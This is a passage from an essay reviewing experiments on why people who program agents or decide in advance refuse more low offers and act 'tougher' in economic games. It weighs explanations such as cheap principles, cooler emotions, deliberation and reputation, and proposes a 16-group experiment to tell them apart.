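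The number of cases people have to consider doesn't seem to explain the gap. Chen and Schonger's *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* reports a laboratory experiment in Germany in which some responders marked whether they would accept each possible share of €1, while others named only the smallest share they would accept. Acceptance was only about 4 percentage points lower among those who named one number. If going through every case made people stricter, we would expect acceptance to be higher in that group.

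People who answered every possible offer in advance accepted less often than people who responded directly to one actual offer. The difference was 18 points with neutral wording and 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject". Both figures may be too high, because Chen and Schonger adjusted for the size of the offer by fitting a straight line. Acceptance usually levels off once offers are close to even, so a straight line can underestimate acceptance of the middling offers that people actually receive.

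Their online experiment is simpler and avoids this problem by counting only each person's answer to the offer actually made. Among 78 people responding to offers from a 50-cent pot, 92% of those who decided directly accepted, compared with about 72% of those who decided in advance. With so few people, the true difference could be from about 4 to 37 percentage points.

Neither experiment involved a machine, so the results support the view that people refuse more because they decide in advance, not because an agent acts for them. According to Chen and Schonger, standard theory is right that timing makes no difference if people care only about money, but it can be wrong if what a person decides for one situation affects how she feels in another.

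For instance, a responder may enjoy being someone who doesn't put up with insulting offers. In a simple version of this idea, she refuses if

s > p × c,

where s is the satisfaction of refusing, c is what she gives up, and p is the chance that she will have to give it up. Suppose the satisfaction is worth 2 tickets to her and the offer is 3. If the offer is already on the screen, p is 1 and she accepts. If she is filling out a form and thinks there is a 20% chance of such an offer, refusing costs her only 0.6 tickets on average, so she tells her agent to refuse. Her principles are the same in both cases, but they are cheaper to hold in advance.

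Principles may be cheap in instructions because a rule costs money only if the situation it covers arises. That would explain the refusals without any change in how people think. It would also explain why writing rules didn't make people more honest about dice. Any given number has about an 84% chance of coming up at least once in ten rolls, so an honest rule for a roll of 1 will probably cost money. But it doesn't explain why rule-writers were less honest than people who reported their own rolls, or why offers were larger, since a proposer's agent is certain to make the offer she chooses.

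A good deal of evidence suggests that deciding in advance often makes no difference. Brandts and Charness reviewed 29 comparisons of direct choice with the strategy method, in which people decide in advance, and 16 found no difference. De Melo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Brandts and Charness that found no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in which people who programmed cars cooperated more than people who chose directly.

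*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) describes the largest and newest test, an online experiment in which over 8,000 people played a prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first, or a small ultimatum game. The strategy method did not appear to change how readily people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes. The first player in each game had only two options, so a person deciding in advance had to consider just two cases. Two cases may not call for a rule, which could reconcile this result with the rule-for-every-case explanation. But the German responders who named a single number didn't have to consider many cases either, and they still refused more. Because the newer experiment had over 8,000 people, compared with a few hundred, its result should make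 us less confident that deciding in advance caused the change in refusals in the agent experiments.

Advance decisions that differ from direct ones aren't always kinder. Chen and Schonger also used a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. People who decided in advance returned a third as much as people who saw what they had received. In a prisoner's dilemma with three players, people who decided in advance were also more willing to punish those who had failed to cooperate. Refusing a low offer, returning less and punishing more all leave the other player worse off, so "tougher" may describe people who decide in advance better than "fairer". The agents that were kinder mostly belonged to people with nothing to respond to yet, such as proposers, though the collective-risk agents that made up for other players' low contributions are an exception.

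### Cooler emotions

The economist George Loewenstein called a common error of prediction the "hot–cold empathy gap". People who are calm tend to underestimate how much anger, fear or hunger will affect what they do, and people in the grip of such a feeling find it hard to imagine not having it. The mistake usually becomes clear when the moment arrives and a person breaks her resolution. If an agent acts for her, she doesn't get the chance to break it and discover the mistake, because the agent carries out what she wanted when she was calm.

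The collective-risk experiment by Terrucha and colleagues fits this explanation fairly well. When people could give only 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, a player who wanted to give less than a fair share had to give nothing. When they could also give 1 or 3, that player could give 1, which the researchers suspect provokes the rest of the group less than giving nothing. Agents raised contributions with three options but not with five, as we would expect if they help by keeping angry people from retaliating. But an agent with five options is also harder to program well, which might explain the difference instead.

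The refusals are harder to explain. If people refuse low offers because they are angry, calm people should refuse fewer. In a 2005 study by Falk and colleagues, victims of selfish behaviour did punish it more when they decided on the spot than when they decided in advance. In a 2011 experiment by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, responders who had to wait about ten minutes after seeing a low offer were far more likely to accept it than those who answered at once. So people accept more low offers when they calm down after seeing them, but they accepted fewer when they programmed an agent before the offers arrived.

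Supporters of the emotional explanation could reply that people felt temptation more strongly than anger, since 3 tickets on a screen are harder to turn down than 3 tickets on a form. That is hard to believe when the tickets were worth so little. They could also reply that people filling out the form overestimated how insulted they would feel. Both replies are possible, but the second assumes the opposite of the error Loewenstein usually describes. Without measurements of what people felt, an emotional explanation can account for either more refusals or fewer.

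*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, by de Melo and colleagues, explains the self-driving car results by salience, suggesting that the reward stands out less when people instruct a machine. This resembles the idea that temptation provokes less emotion when people give instructions. But a reward can stand out less without any change in emotion, so measuring feelings alone wouldn't test the salience explanation.

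### Thinking it over

People who program agents may also think harder, and de Melo and colleagues often describe them as more deliberative. But David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak made the well-known claim that thinking harder makes people less cooperative. In 2012, they reported that people gave more in a public goods game when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. They argued that cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, so it becomes a habit, and that people who stop to reflect notice that it doesn't benefit them in an anonymous game. If they were right, the extra thought involved in programming a car should have made people more selfish.

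The claim has not held up well. In a replication published in 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment. Counting everyone, including those who missed the time limit, people under time pressure gave 8.6 percentage points more than the others in the original data, but 0.4 points less in the replication. When the researchers excluded everyone who had missed the time limit, the time-pressure group gave about 10 points more, but this excluded about two thirds of that group and very few of the others. People who can read the instructions and answer within ten seconds probably differ from those who can't, so the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

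Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments in 2020 and found a small overall tendency for intuition to favour cooperation. They found no clear effect when they excluded six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion rather than reason.

These results remove an objection to the idea that deliberation makes people more cooperative, but they are also evidence against it. If extra thought made people much more cooperative, people in a hurry would have given noticeably less, and they didn't. However, waiting ten seconds isn't much like designing an agent. Writing a whole program did improve students' play in the game with shrinking doors, but describing a strategy didn't help online workers, and filling out a bargaining form is more like describing a strategy. The people who bargained directly could also think for as long as they liked.

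### Reputation

De Melo and colleagues rejected reputation as an explanation partly because their participants were anonymous. But people who are used to being judged may be careful about their reputations out of habit, even when they are anonymous.

People who used the strategy method had no agent that could represent them again, yet they refused low offers about as often as people with agents. This is a stronger argument against reputation as the explanation, though the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

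The dice experiments are evidence against the explanation that the gap comes from concern about what the researchers think. A false rule is a written record of a lie, so people who cared how they looked should have lied less when writing rules, but participants lied more.

Reputation probably matters more when other people are watching, and it seemed to when Andreoni and Serra-Garcia announced some people's answers to the room. A driver might well pick a more considerate profile for her car if her neighbours could see which one it used. Reputation is a weak explanation for the gap among anonymous online participants.

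### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most experiments so far change several things at once. Someone instructing an agent decides earlier than someone choosing directly, often considers more cases, uses a machine and may feel calmer. Researchers could change these one at a time to find out which of them matters.

Suppose they run an ultimatum game with 20 tickets and recruit only responders. The offers would come from real proposers in an earlier session, so the researchers could pass on plenty of low ones without deceiving anyone. Most responders would decide before seeing their offer, and the researchers would randomly vary four things:

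- whether the offer arrives a minute later or a week later
- whether the responder answers only for an offer of 3 tickets or for all 21 possible offers
- whether a software agent delivers the answer or the researchers simply apply it
- whether the responder or another participant keeps the tickets

This makes 16 groups. Responders who answer only for an offer of 3 would decide on the spot if they received a different offer. The researchers would compare responses to an offer of 3 across all groups. The instructions would have to state who keeps the tickets, because von Schenk and colleagues found that people who don't know where a machine's earnings go often assume that nobody gets them.

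Three more groups would see the offer first. One would answer immediately for themselves, another immediately for somebody else, and the last for themselves after a ten-minute wait.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Abstract thinking | More refusals with a week's delay than with a minute's, and higher abstraction scores |
| Future self as another person | A week's delay changes refusals in the same direction as choosing for someone else |
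| A rule for every case | More refusals when people answer for 21 offers than for one |
| Cooler emotion | A ten-minute wait changes refusals in the same direction as deciding in advance |
| An agent's reputation | More refusals with a software agent than without one |

The researchers could also test whether responders are more willing to refuse low offers in advance because they may never have to give up the money. They could truthfully tell some responders that low offers were common in their session and others that they were rare. If this explanation is right, responders giving instructions in advance should refuse more often when they expect low offers to be rare.

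Deliberation is harder to isolate, because any of these changes might also make people think for longer. Researchers could test its effect by having a random half of every group write down one reason to accept and one to refuse before answering. This would be better than timing the answers, since people who answer slowly may differ in other ways from people who answer quickly.

The researchers would also measure how angry, tempted or worried people felt and how abstractly they were thinking, using a form whose abstract and concrete descriptions sound equally nice. Only half of the participants should answer these questions before deciding, because answering might change what they choose. These measurements couldn't prove that abstraction or emotion caused the refusals, for the same reason that mediation analysis couldn't prove that salience did. But they could rule out an explanation. For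 example, if people with agents refused more without thinking more abstractly, abstraction couldn't be the reason.

With 16 groups of 200 people, each of the four comparisons would have 1,600 people per side, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.1. The experiment could still miss an effect on abstraction as small as 0.08, since Calderon and colleagues calculate that the same chance of detecting it requires 4,927 people. But abstraction would have to change by far more than that to explain a difference in refusals as large as 0.62, and an experiment of this size would almost certainly detect such a change.

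The four changes might also make no difference, even though all 16 groups refused more than the people who saw their offer first. The cause would then have to be something the 16 groups shared. If the ten-minute wait didn't raise refusals either, the most likely cause would be that none of them had yet seen three tickets they could actually have.
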